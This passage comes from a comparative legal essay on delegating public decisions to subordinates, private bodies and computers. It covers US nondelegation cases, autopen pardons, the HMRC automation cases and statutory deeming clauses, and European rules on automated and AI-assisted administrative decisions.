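The presumption in favour of subordinates is broader than the English rule because it extends to agencies that no minister heads. But it is still only a presumption, and the Attorney General's general power to delegate was not enough to make John Sarcone's subpoenas in New York valid.

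### What an agency must keep when a private body helps

The Constitution limits Congress's ability to give power directly to private people. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* describes this limit, the private nondelegation doctrine, as a restriction on private actors' exercise of congressional power. A separate, better-known rule governs how much power Congress may give to government agencies. It requires only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and Kreft recounts that the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lack of one since 1935.

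The leading case on delegation to private bodies is *Carter v Carter Coal Co* (1936). A statute allowed the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, to agree on maximum working hours that would bind every other producer. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the power went to private businesses whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they regulated.

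Congress tried again with a scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co v Adkins* (1940) because the producers were now helping a public body that had authority over them.

A later dispute over horse racing was about how much authority the public body needs. Congress had let a private organisation write safety rules for the sport, subject to approval by the Federal Trade Commission, which could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the arrangement unconstitutional because the commission could not replace the organisation's policy choices with its own. Congress quickly gave the commission power to add to and modify the rules, and appeals courts accepted the revised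 arrangement for rule-making.

The Supreme Court again considered an agency's reliance on a private body in *FCC v Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates how much the fund will need and how much revenue the telephone companies will have. The FCC uses these estimates to set the percentage of revenue that the telephone companies must pay. The Fifth Circuit had called the charge a "misbegotten tax", as SCOTUSblog reports, and had doubted that the FCC could lawfully give the non-profit such a large part in setting it.

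The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. According to the summary in SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the FCC had kept "all decision-making authority" and relied on the company "only for non-binding advice". According to Oyez, a website on the Supreme Court's cases, the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, reviews its projections, revises them if necessary and makes the final decision. The FCC's rules also forbid the company from making policy or interpreting unclear parts of the law.

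These are mostly powers that the FCC holds, and the ruling did not depend on its using them often. Under its rules, the company's projections count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Fifth Circuit had been troubled by how little the FCC seemed to change the projections, but the scheme survived, which suggests that real authority to revise a figure can be enough even if the agency usually leaves it alone. But estimating next quarter's revenue is fairly technical, and a court might expect an agency to look more closely at outside advice on whether to revoke somebody's licence.

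No federal statute adapts these rules to AI. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (*United States*, 2026) found no national legislation that gives public authorities an explicit legal basis for using AI, although a federal inventory listed 2,133 uses at 41 agencies. An agency that wants to rely on software must therefore follow the general rules that courts wrote for delegation to subordinates, state commissions and private companies.

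### The autopen and President Biden's pardons

An autopen is a machine that copies a person's signature with a real pen. It performs the last physical step of an official act and contributes nothing to the decision. The main American authority on it is *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. Under the Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". The White House had asked whether, once the president had decided to approve a bill, a subordinate could put the president's signature on it, for example by autopen.

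The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a subordinate could affix the President's signature to a bill at the President's direction. It argued that the drafters of the Constitution used "sign" in its established legal sense, which did not require a person's own hand. In a case from 1632, officers of a royal forest had agreed that one of them would seal a document for all, and his seal was as valid as if each had used his own. In 1701 an English judge held that a man could orally authorise somebody else to write his name on a bill of exchange, an early form of cheque. American courts followed the same rule after independence. Many of them held a deed void if an agent signed it in the agent's own name, because the act had to be the principal's.

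The office also cited government opinions that had applied this rule to other documents, and found nothing in past presidential practice that ruled it out. But it stressed that it was not suggesting that a president could delegate the decision to approve a bill. The subordinate supplies the signature only after the president has decided. Blackman (2013) quotes a White House correspondent's count that President Obama had signed four of more than 700 bills by autopen. The fourth extended a ban on plastic guns, and Obama approved it while abroad.

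In two wiretapping cases in 1974, the US Supreme Court distinguished between who made a decision and whose name was on the paperwork. A statute allowed only the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General he had specially designated, to authorise an application for a wiretap. In *United States v Giordano*, the Attorney General's executive assistant had approved the request himself and put the Attorney General's initials on the memorandum. The court excluded the evidence. In *United States v Chavez*, the Attorney General had personally approved one of the wiretaps, but the documents named the wrong official. The court allowed that evidence because the right person had made the decision. The same distinction decided Gerry Adams's appeal in Britain, where a junior minister could sign a detention order but not decide whether to make it.

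A pardon depends even less on a signature. Several legal experts said the Constitution does not require the president to sign one directly (Sherman and Jacobson, 2025, *Are Biden pardons ‘void’ because he used an autopen?*). In a 1929 memorandum, the Solicitor General, the government's chief advocate in the Supreme Court, had already advised that no law prescribes how a president must record clemency. In *Rosemond v Hudgins* (2024), the Fourth Circuit held that clemency need not be in writing. The prisoner, who claimed that President Trump had commuted his sentence during a telephone call, still lost because the court found that Trump had expressed only an intention to do so.

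In March 2025, Trump nevertheless declared that President Biden's use of an autopen voided his pardons of members of the congressional committee on the 2021 Capitol riot. He also claimed, without evidence, that Biden had neither known about the documents nor approved them, according to Axios' *Trump says autopen use makes Biden's pardons for Jan. 6 panel "VOID"* (2025). Trump ordered an investigation in June, and in December he announced that he was terminating every Biden pardon signed by autopen. Jacobson (2025) concluded in *No, Donald Trump can’t unilaterally revoke Biden ‘autopen’ pardons* that a president has no power to do this.

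Trump's claim that a machine's signature invalidates a pardon has almost no legal support. In November 2025, his own administration had to explain why several of his pardons had appeared online with identical signatures. It said he had signed them all himself and blamed technical and staffing problems. Fortune (2025) noted that the error did not affect the pardons' validity. His separate claim that aides issued pardons without Biden deciding to grant them would be serious if proven, because neither section 301 nor the 2005 opinion would allow that.

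Investigators seem to have understood this. According to KRDO, an official told reporters that prosecutors were examining whether aides had used the autopen for actions Biden had not authorised. CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* later reported that prosecutors had dropped the case because they could not find a legal basis for pursuing it. The Justice Department did not confirm this. FOX 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it’s still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026) reported in March that the inquiry was apparently still open.

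The dispute then turned to the pardon of Anthony Fauci, who had helped lead the government's response to Covid-19. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Marshall (2026) wrote to the Justice Department, asking it to appoint a special counsel to examine, among other things, whether Biden had personally authorised Fauci's pardon. Trump told reporters, "He was pardoned by Biden and I respect that" (Bryant, 2026, *Trump Says He 'Respects' Biden's Anthony Fauci Pardon Amid Outcry*). *Trump Just Said What He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon* (Charles, 2026) reports that Trump still had doubts about the autopen but would not challenge the pardon.

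Biden told the *New York Times* in July 2025 that he had made the clemency decisions himself. He and his aides said that for the largest groups of prisoners, he had approved the criteria and not each name. Prison officials then kept sending corrections, and his staff ran the final list through the autopen without asking him to approve the small changes. A president can pardon a category of people without naming them, as President Carter did in 1977 for men who had evaded the Vietnam draft. Biden's staff only had to apply his criteria if those settled who qualified, but they may have made some of the choices themselves if the criteria left room for judgment.

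Schemmel (2026), in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*, also describes internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct clemency grants that had not gone through the Office of the Pardon Attorney, which normally examines applications. When a grant did not make clear whom or what it covered, they had to work out what the president had decided.

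## Statutes that count a computer's output as an official act, from 1998

The law on subordinates and outsiders assumes that the help office holders receive comes from people or organisations. If a computer decides a benefits claim, no official has acted in the minister's name and nobody has received a delegated power. A department could argue that the Carltona principle also covers the computer, but if judges disagreed, a great many decisions could be invalid. In the late 1990s, legislatures began to settle the matter by statute.

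Justice Perry argued for such statutes in a 2014 paper quoted in *Computer says “no”* (Hogan-Doran 2017). Like Sales, she warned about stretching the Carltona principle to automated systems, and she added that a power to delegate to a person may not allow an agency to "delegate" to a program. She wrote that authority to use such systems should be "transparent and express", and asked who the decision-maker would be: the programmer, the policy-maker, the authorised official or the computer itself. The term "delegate" suits a computer poorly, because a human delegate decides independently and a program never truly acts independently of its programmer or the agency.

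A deeming clause treats a computer's output as the decision of a named office holder, which avoids the question of delegation. Lawyers often cite four statutes as having such clauses, one on British benefits and three on immigration, but only the Australian and New Zealand statutes contain wording that does this.

### Four clauses compared

The oldest of these statutes is the UK Parliament's *Social Security Act 1998*. Under section 2, the Secretary of State's decisions under listed benefits legislation may be made by "an officer of his acting under his authority" or by a computer. Parliament thus listed the computer alongside the official who acts under the Carltona principle. Section 2 does not expressly treat the output as the Secretary of State's decision, but it hardly needs to, because it covers only decisions that the Secretary of State already had to make.

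Section 495A of Australia's *Migration Act 1958* is more explicit. It lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the minister is "taken to have" made them. LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, dates the section to 2001. Section 496 lets the minister delegate powers to "a person", so the Act distinguishes using a program from appointing a delegate.

Under section 28 of New Zealand's *Immigration Act 2009*, an automated visa decision counts "for all purposes" as the decision of an authorised immigration officer, not the minister. Someone who applied from inside the country can generally ask an immigration officer for written reasons for a refusal, and that right seems to apply even if no officer saw the application.

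Canada's clause, section 186.1 of the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001), dates from 2015 and does not deem a system's output to be an official's act. It provides that the minister or an officer may use an automated system "to make a decision", so the decision seems to belong to whoever uses the system. This reading is easy to apply when an officer opens a file and runs a program on it, but harder when the system works through a queue of applications by itself. The clause begins "for greater certainty", a phrase Canadian drafters use when they think the law already allows something.

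The four legislatures also differed on who must control the program. In Britain, the person "responsible" for the computer's operation must be an officer, or a contractor who could have made the decision. In Australia, the program must be "under the Minister's control". A similar clause in Australia's *National Health Act 1953* lets the minister arrange for programs under the control of the departmental secretary, which is probably closer to how departments work. These clauses define neither "responsible" nor "control". An official responsible for a computer's operation might only have to keep it running, or might have to answer for what it decides.

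Canada requires only that the minister make the system available to officers. New Zealand's main provision requires the system to apply "criteria predetermined in accordance with immigration instructions", which are policy rules that the minister certifies. This requirement does not appear in the subsections on interim visas, which let people stay while the department considers an application, or on requests to travel under a visa waiver.

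All four clauses cover a wide range of decisions. The British list includes war pensions, child support and most of the main benefits, and Parliament has added new benefits, such as Universal Credit, as it created them. Canada's clause covers the whole Act except the employment minister's work. New Zealand's allows a system to grant or refuse visas and entry permission, and to rank people who express interest in applying. A system may also confirm that somebody is a New Zealand citizen, but only if the person can have a human check instead.

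Australia's clause covers the main provisions on visas, and the minister can add others by legislative instrument. In 2012 a senator asked what authority the immigration department had for letting a computer program run SkillSelect, which invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The department answered that the power to issue invitations fell within the listed provisions (Australian Parliament, *Question Taken on Notice*, 2012). Parliament excluded section 48B, which allows only the minister personally to lift the bar on repeat applications for protection. The Act does not list section 351, the personal power in *Davis*, either. The minister could try to add it, but a court would probably be reluctant to find that a program's output satisfied the word "personally".

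Departments have used these powers less than the wording allows. A manager at Immigration New Zealand told RNZ (2022) that a new system did not use AI and could not decline a visa application automatically. She must have been describing the system and not the law, because the Act allows automatic refusals and *Automated electronic decision making*, in the department's manual, restates that power. Canada's immigration department also says its system never refuses anyone by itself. But New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that automated tools sort hundreds of thousands of temporary visa applications a year before an officer opens the file, and that applicants cannot tell how the sorting affected the result.

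Only Australia wrote a special rule for correcting a computer's mistakes. Under section 495B, the minister may replace a program's decision if an official certificate states that the program "was not functioning correctly". The new decision must be allowed under the same provision as the original and be more favourable to the applicant. The minister has no duty to consider using this power, even if an applicant asks.

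Elsewhere, people use the ordinary routes to get a computer's decision changed or reviewed. A British claimant can ask the department to revise a benefits decision and can then usually appeal to a tribunal. Section 2 also covers decisions on revision, so a computer may apparently make those too. The tribunal would then be the first place where a person had to look at the claim. In New Zealand, an officer or the minister can change the conditions on a visa that a system granted. A Canadian applicant who wants a court to review a decision needs the Federal Court's permission.

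### Tax penalties without a tax officer

His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, automated much of its work without any clause as broad as section 2. Tax statutes gave many routine tasks to "an officer of the Board", meaning an HMRC official. A narrower provision let a computer complete an assessment once officials had decided to make it and taken the decisions needed to calculate the amount. Taxpayers eventually noticed that this provision did not cover all the work HMRC had automated.

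Khan Properties Ltd filed a tax return on 16 May 2017 that was due on 31 March, and HMRC issued a penalty in the meantime. The statute allowed an authorised officer to impose a penalty of the amount that was correct or appropriate "in his opinion". According to Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017), the notice came from "HMRC CT Services" and named no official, although it contained the words "I attach". HMRC's manual showed that its computers issued such penalties automatically.

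Judge Richard Thomas of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears most tax appeals, held that the law required a "flesh and blood human being" to decide on the penalty. A computer could then carry out that officer's instructions. The notice also had to name the officer, so that the company knew where to send an appeal. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, called the case HMRC's first public defeat over this kind of automation. Thomas confined his ruling to one type of company tax penalty. First-tier decisions do not bind other judges, but some followed the same reasoning.

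In the First-tier Tribunal's *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018), a firm challenged three penalties, totalling £1,750, for late returns about agency workers. The judge ordered HMRC to name the officer who had decided on the penalties and to explain how. HMRC asked for more time so that its policy staff could consider the question, then admitted that its computers had issued the penalties automatically and it could not name an officer. The judge cancelled the penalties. He added that if HMRC's policy was to let a computer determine such penalties with no human intervention, the policy was "inconsistent with the law".

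HMRC had more success with notices to file, which tell people that they must complete a tax return. Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw had won their appeals against late-filing penalties because no named officer had given them such a notice. The Upper Tribunal reversed both decisions in *Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs v Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw* (2019). It held that an HMRC officer must have authorised the notice but need not be identified in it.

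According to HMRC's evidence, a team of officers wrote the criteria for who had to file a return and kept them up to date. Computers searched the database for taxpayers who met the criteria, and a few officers checked a sample of 200 cases. HMRC sent the digital notices itself, and a private company, Communisis, posted the paper ones. The Upper Tribunal thought the officers' involvement was enough, since they had decided the criteria and left others only to implement them.

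The tribunal found human authority in the rules that the computer applied, without making the computer an officer. Those rules worked like the objective criteria that a minister could set under *Davis*. This reasoning suits a notice to file, because the relevant facts can be settled in advance. It is less suited to the penalty in *Khan Properties*, where the statute required an officer's opinion about the right amount.

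In October 2019, before the Upper Tribunal's decision that December, a Treasury minister announced a law to put beyond doubt that HMRC's large-scale automation "is, and always has been" lawful. Whiscombe (2024) explains in *Assessing by computer* that the government thought the change necessary because taxpayers kept winning cases in which HMRC could not show that a human had been involved.

The result was section 103 of the UK's *Finance Act 2020*. HMRC may now act "by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise" wherever tax legislation allows an officer to act, with the same legal effect. The section lists six examples, including notices to file and the type of penalty decision at issue in *Khan Properties*. It applies as if it had always been in force. Taxpayers who had obtained a ruling in their favour before 11 March 2020 could generally keep the benefit of it, but those whose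 appeals were still pending could no longer argue that an officer had to act.

### Peter Marano's appeal

One of those people, Peter Marano, received a notice to file for 2012–13 but did not send in a return until 2017. HMRC assessed his tax for that year at £5,744,219 and added penalties of £574,422, even though he had voluntarily paid tax on the gain years before. He argued, among other things, that HMRC had not proved that any officer was involved in the notice or the penalties. The First-tier Tribunal rejected this argument in April 2020, three months before section 103 became law. It inferred that officers must have authorised the computer program.

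The Upper Tribunal, in *Marano v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2023), thought the evidence was far too weak to support that inference. HMRC had produced little more than computer records showing that the documents had gone out. Nobody had explained who designed the system, and because HMRC outsourced some functions, the tribunal could not safely assume that the computers were HMRC's own. Marano would have won this point under the old law, but the tribunal held that section 103 now required HMRC to show only that a notice was genuinely its own. A taxpayer could still challenge the notice for other reasons.

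Marano's lawyer argued that section 103 only let HMRC use computers for administrative work and did not remove the need for an officer to make the decision. He said "HMRC" meant its commissioners and officers together. The Court of Appeal, in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), unanimously disagreed. Lady Justice Asplin held that "HMRC" meant the department itself, since on Marano's reading the section would have done little more than let officers do what they could already do. She added that if HMRC still had to prove an officer's involvement, Parliament would not have needed the exception for taxpayers who had already won.

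The headline of LexisNexis' *Court of Appeal (England and Wales) confirms HMRC may issue automated notices* (2024), a legal news summary, adds that AI decision-making is "not authorised". Asplin did write in the judgment that "Section 103 is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence", but this remark was not part of the court's ruling, and the headline presents both points as though the judges had decided them.

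The remark was not needed to decide the appeal. Just before it, Asplin noted that both sides agreed HMRC had no computers "which make decisions themselves", so neither side had a reason to argue about AI. She did not define AI or explain why the section excluded it. Earlier in the judgment, she had said that the court was "not concerned with" whether section 103 would allow a process with no human involvement. That question is close to the one about AI, and it would be odd for the court to leave the first open and then settle the second in a single sentence.

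The remark is *obiter*, meaning that later courts need not follow it, but tribunals would still take it seriously, particularly since the other two judges agreed with Asplin's judgment. HMRC would be rash to rely on section 103 alone if it wanted an AI system to decide on penalties. Even if that section does not authorise such decisions, HMRC could look for authority elsewhere. The remark also does not prevent an officer from using AI to help analyse a return and then making the decision.

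Asplin reasoned that a public body "can only act through individuals whether they use computers or not". The First-tier Tribunal had earlier dismissed as incredible the idea that an AI "capable of deciding its own parameters" controlled HMRC's system in 2013. Both she and the tribunal assumed that ordinary automation carries out choices people have already made. An AI system that assesses a taxpayer's excuse for filing late would do something different, even if officials had written its instructions.

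### Whether the clauses cover systems that exercise judgment

In Marano's case, the lawyers briefly mentioned the principle that a statute is "always speaking", which lets courts apply old words to things that did not exist when the legislature used them. The court found it unnecessary to consider the point. If the principle applies, it helps a government that wants to use AI, because a language model runs on a computer and is a computer program in the ordinary sense of both terms.

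The range of decisions covered also favours a broad reading. Section 2 applies to "any" listed decision. Section 495A applies to whatever the minister "may, or must" do under the designated provisions, and "may" normally means that the minister has a discretion. Under Universal Credit, for example, the department can reduce the payments of a claimant who misses an appointment without "good reason". Deciding whether a sick child or a cancelled bus is a good reason takes judgment, but the wording of section 2 does not prevent a computer from making that decision. New Zealand's reference to predetermined criteria shows that a legislature could exclude some kinds of program when it wanted to. Germany's general clause on automated decisions expressly excludes discretionary decisions.

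However, the people who wrote the older clauses were almost certainly thinking of programs that applied fixed rules. Counsel, the English barristers' magazine, observes that section 2 presumes human responsibility for the computer and dates from long before the widespread use of AI and large language models. HMRC's explanation of what became section 103 referred to "routine tasks". An Australian government guide of 2007, as Hogan-Doran notes, assumed that people would continue to make discretionary decisions. But courts interpreting a statute give such material less weight than the statute's wording and purpose. The Australian guide was only advisory and appeared six years after section 495A, and Asplin gave "little or no weight" to the documents about section 103.

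The requirement of control may be a bigger obstacle. As Sales pointed out, nobody can work out in advance what many AI systems will do with a given application, as they could by reading the code of a fixed-rule program, so a minister might struggle to show that such a system was under ministerial control. But the law accepts that ministers control their departments even though they cannot predict what each official will decide. If control means being able to instruct, monitor, correct and switch off a system, a department could probably satisfy the test with AI, provided it actually did those things. A department that bought a system it could not inspect, and then left it unsupervised, would have a much weaker case.

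A narrower argument relies on the text of the Australian Act. Many visa decisions depend on whether the minister is "satisfied" of something, which is a state of mind. Where the minister delegates the health part of a visa decision to a person, section 496 provides that the minister is satisfied if the delegate is. Section 495A has no equivalent sentence about programs. It treats the minister as having made the decision, but does not expressly treat the minister as having been satisfied. This could matter because an Australian court held in *Pintarich* (2018) that a decision ordinarily requires a mental process. The government could reply that section 495A also covers "something else related to" making a decision, and that this includes forming a view about the applicant. The reply seems reasonable, since almost no visa decision could be automated if the clause did not cover the minister's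 satisfaction.

Even if a clause covers an AI system, it determines only whose decision the output is, not whether that decision is lawful. If the minister is taken to have refused a visa, a court can still ask whether the refusal took account of everything the law required. HR Career's *Automated concern raised* quotes an Australian parliamentary committee's warning that automation may fetter a discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". The committee was examining regulations that let a program decide, among other things, whether some visa holders could study sensitive technologies.

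AI might reduce that risk. A language model can read an applicant's letter about an unusual family situation, whereas a fixed-rule program may have no field to record it. But the department would then have to show what the model had considered, and the model's output might not reveal that reliably. The objection to a fixed-rule program is usually that nobody could make an exception, but with an AI system the department may be unable to explain why it made an exception for one applicant and not for another.

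New Zealand's main clause is the hardest to extend to AI. A model that has learned from past cases which applicants to refuse is not applying criteria that the minister certified beforehand, since it has in effect worked out its own. A language model that applied the certified instructions to each application would more plausibly fall within the Act, because the criteria would be predetermined, even though the model's understanding of a phrase such as "good character" would not be. The department could argue for AI much more easily for interim visas and visa waivers, where the Act does not mention predetermined criteria.

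The Australian rule on errors was also designed with older programs in mind. If a program makes a mistake adding up points for age and work experience, an official can certify that it was not functioning correctly. But an AI system that gives too little weight to an applicant's family ties may be working as its developers intended. Its decision could be unreasonable with no malfunction to certify, so the applicant would have to rely on a tribunal or court instead of section 495B.

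## European law on decisions made without a human official

Deeming clauses specify who is treated as having made a decision that a computer produced. Most European legislatures and courts have instead asked whether a public body may leave a decision to a machine at all. In the European Union, their shared starting point is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Since May 2018, Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

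Under Article 22's three exceptions, a fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Public bodies mostly need legal authorisation, since they seldom contract with citizens, and someone who depends on a benefit can hardly refuse consent freely. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. Each member state can therefore decide whether to let its officials automate decisions, and they have decided quite differently. Article 22 protects only human beings, so it would not cover an automatic penalty on a company, like the one HMRC imposed on Khan Properties.

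### Germany's bar on automating discretion

Germany's general Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 mentioned decisions that officials made with the help of automatic devices. Since January 2017, section 35a has also covered decisions with no human involvement. Under that section, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act (a binding decision on an individual case, such as a permit) entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation.

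German lawyers use "discretion" for an authority's choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to order the owner of an illegal building to demolish it. A "margin of appreciation" is the authority's latitude in judging whether the conditions are met, where courts leave that evaluation largely to the authority, as with the mark in a state examination.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany* that, under Section 35a, an agency may let a computer make a decision only if a provision for that specific field authorises it. The legislature, not the agency, therefore chooses which procedures are suitable. HMRC's old practice of automating first and defending its authority later would have broken this rule.

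The reform began with a 2016 act that allowed fully automatic tax assessments. The legislature extended this to the general act and the social welfare code because it tries to keep the three codes parallel. But the tax and welfare codes use a looser test than the general act, permitting full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. In tax, an official steps in if risk-management software flags the return, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer requests it in a special section of the form. Under the general act, an authority that automates must still consider relevant facts that a person supplies and that the automatic procedure would miss.

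Some German scholars doubted whether a machine could issue an administrative act, since nobody forms an intention to decide. An Australian court raised much the same doubt in *Pintarich*. Other German scholars reply that the law already accepts official decisions without an intention behind them. Under some statutes, for example, an application counts as approved if the authority does not answer in time. They also point out that traffic light signals are binding orders.

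The exact scope of the bar on discretion is harder to settle. Some statutory terms, such as "prevailing public interest", involve neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, because a court can fully review how they are applied and, in theory, they have one right answer. Some scholars would still exclude them from automation because applying them takes judgment, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for this in the section's legislative history. Arguably, a computer could also make a formally discretionary decision if only one lawful outcome remains in the case or if the authority has bound itself by internal guidelines. The guidelines would then serve the same purpose as the criteria that HMRC's officers wrote for notices to file.

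An authority that automates a decision without the necessary legal provision acts unlawfully, but scholars generally think the decision is not void. It stands until someone has it set aside, and a court may overlook the defect if it made no difference to the result. If the automated decision required discretion, the flaw is more serious because nobody exercised that discretion, and the decision may be void.

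Since 2017, legislatures have authorised full automation in only a few fields. The best-known examples are broadcasting fee notices, since 2020, and vehicle registration. Seven of the sixteen German states copied section 35a into their own procedural laws. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 goes further by allowing full automation without a specific legal provision, even for decisions that involve discretion. Instead, authorities must regularly check that their algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and must offer advice and hearings offline.

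Bavaria could do this because states regulate their own administration. The federal legislature can also depart from section 35a, because more specific statutes take precedence over the general act. The bar on fully automating discretionary decisions therefore restrains agencies much more than it restrains lawmakers. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German authorities have barely used fully automated systems. Software that advises officials is much more common, and German law places few restrictions on it.

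### Self-learning algorithms in France

French law had long prevented authorities from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on a computer-generated profile. In 2018, when Parliament adapted French law to the GDPR, it relaxed this rule by allowing authorities to base individual administrative decisions on an algorithm alone, subject to safeguards. A group of senators referred the bill to the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation before it takes effect. They argued that authorities would be giving up their power to assess individual situations, and that nobody could know in advance what rules a self-learning algorithm would apply.

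The Constitutional Council upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It reasoned that the authority had not abandoned its power, because the algorithm would assess each case by rules and criteria that the authority had defined beforehand. It then read conditions into the scheme. The authority must tell the person that an algorithm produced the decision and, on request, explain its main features. It may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it cannot disclose without revealing a protected secret. Anyone who objects can ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority cannot then rely solely on the algorithm. The law also excluded decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health.

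The Constitutional Council largely agreed with the senators about self-learning systems. An authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

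This does not rule out every system that has learned from data, because developers can train and test a model and then freeze it so that it does not change during use. The duty to explain is probably the greater difficulty, because an authority could list the factors a frozen model received and still be unable to explain in detail why the model refused a particular applicant.

### The Italian teachers and the 2025 law

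Italian courts had to settle the question without a statute on automated decisions. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to match teachers to posts when it recruited and transferred them throughout the country. Some teachers were assigned far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got posts those teachers would have preferred. The ministry could not explain the results.

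The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, found for the teachers in ruling 2270 of April 2019. It accepted the use of software and thought that good administration called for it in large, standardised procedures. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. People must write that rule, citizens must be able to understand it, and a judge must be able to review it in full. The court also held that authorities cannot leave discretion to software and must exercise it when they design the program, by providing a reasonable answer for every possible case, however unlikely.

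In ruling 8472 of December 2019, about another group of teachers, the same court went further and saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. Drawing on EU law, including Article 22, it set conditions for their use. The person affected must be able to learn that an algorithm was involved and understand its logic. Someone in the process must be able to check the output and either confirm or reject it. The algorithm must not discriminate. The decision must also be attributable to the body that holds the power, and that body must be able to verify that the result is logical and lawful.

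Unlike a deeming clause, that last condition allows a decision to be attributed to an authority only if the authority can check the output. The education ministry did not meet this condition because nobody could reconstruct how the algorithm had assigned the posts.

Italy's parliament then legislated specifically for AI. Article 14 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, encourages public authorities to use AI to work faster and improve services. They must let people know how the system works and keep its use traceable. They may use AI only to support official decisions, and must respect the human official's autonomy and power to decide. The official remains solely responsible for the decision and the procedure.

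An ordinary program that applies fixed rules can still produce a decision under the 2019 rulings, provided somebody is able to check it, whereas an AI system can only help an official decide. An agency might therefore have an incentive to describe its software as something other than AI. Article 14 also makes the official responsible without specifying how much time or information the official must have, so a caseworker who has to approve several hundred AI-drafted refusals a day is still answerable for all of them.

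### Swedish councils and Finnish officials

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, provides that a decision may be made by one official alone, by several together, or automatically. The government considered that this made a special statute for each agency unnecessary. But municipal committees still could not delegate decisions to a computer program. These elected committees run municipal services and hold most of the decision-making powers, and the Local Government Act let them delegate those powers only to people, such as a committee member or an employee.

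The gap affected Trelleborg, a town on the south coast that had used software to decide some applications for social assistance since 2017. A state agency could do something similar under section 28, but a municipality could not easily identify anyone to whom its committee had given the power. An amendment in July 2022 solved this by allowing committees to use automated decision-making. As in Australia's Migration Act, the legislature made automation a separate way for the committee to act rather than treating the computer as a delegate.

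Swedish law does not expressly limit automation to decisions that involve no discretion. It relies on authorities to choose suitable cases and on the ordinary rules of good administration, such as the duty to give reasons.

Section 118 of Finland's constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, and anyone harmed by an unlawful act can seek both the official's punishment and damages. In 2018 and 2019, the government proposed letting the immigration service automate decisions. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, whose opinions on bills carry great weight because Finland has no constitutional court, objected. The committee noted that if no official took part in a decision, there might be nobody to hold liable under section 118. It wanted general legislation before Parliament authorised individual agencies to automate decisions. Later in 2019, a deputy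 parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration for already making automatic decisions without an adequate legal basis.

The general legislation took effect in May 2023, through amendments to the acts on administrative procedure and on information management. It attaches responsibility to the people who build and approve the system:

- Officials must first identify matters that need no case-by-case judgment. If a matter does need some, an official has to make that part of the assessment before the computer finishes the work.
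- Human beings must write the rules for processing cases in advance, on the basis of the applicable law.
- The authority must document and test the system, and monitor its quality once it is running.
- Before using the system, the authority must make a formal decision to introduce it.

Under Finnish law, everyone who writes, tests or approves the rules for automated decisions does so as an official act and is liable for it under section 118. This moves liability from the individual decision to these earlier steps. If a program wrongly refuses a thousand allowances because a rule misstates the income limit, no official has refused any of them, but the people who wrote the rule, tested it and approved its use are liable for their work. A person whose claim fails can also have a human review it free of charge.

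The requirement that people write the rules excludes AI systems that derive their own rules from data, at least as decision-makers, because an official can hardly be liable for the content of a rule that nobody wrote. Holding officials liable can be difficult even with ordinary software, since punishing an official generally requires personal fault. When a large team builds a system, an error may come from several small oversights, none serious enough to make anyone guilty. The damages claim against the public authority may then be more useful to the citizen.

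### When a score is already the decision

All these national rules depend on knowing when a human has made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that question in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but the company would not disclose how it weighted the factors. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

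In December 2023, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without this rule, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation but might not know how the score worked, while the company that did know would owe nothing under Article 22. The court also treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. EU data protection authorities had taken that view in their 2017 guidelines. Rijo notes that the guidelines also required human involvement to be more than "a token review".

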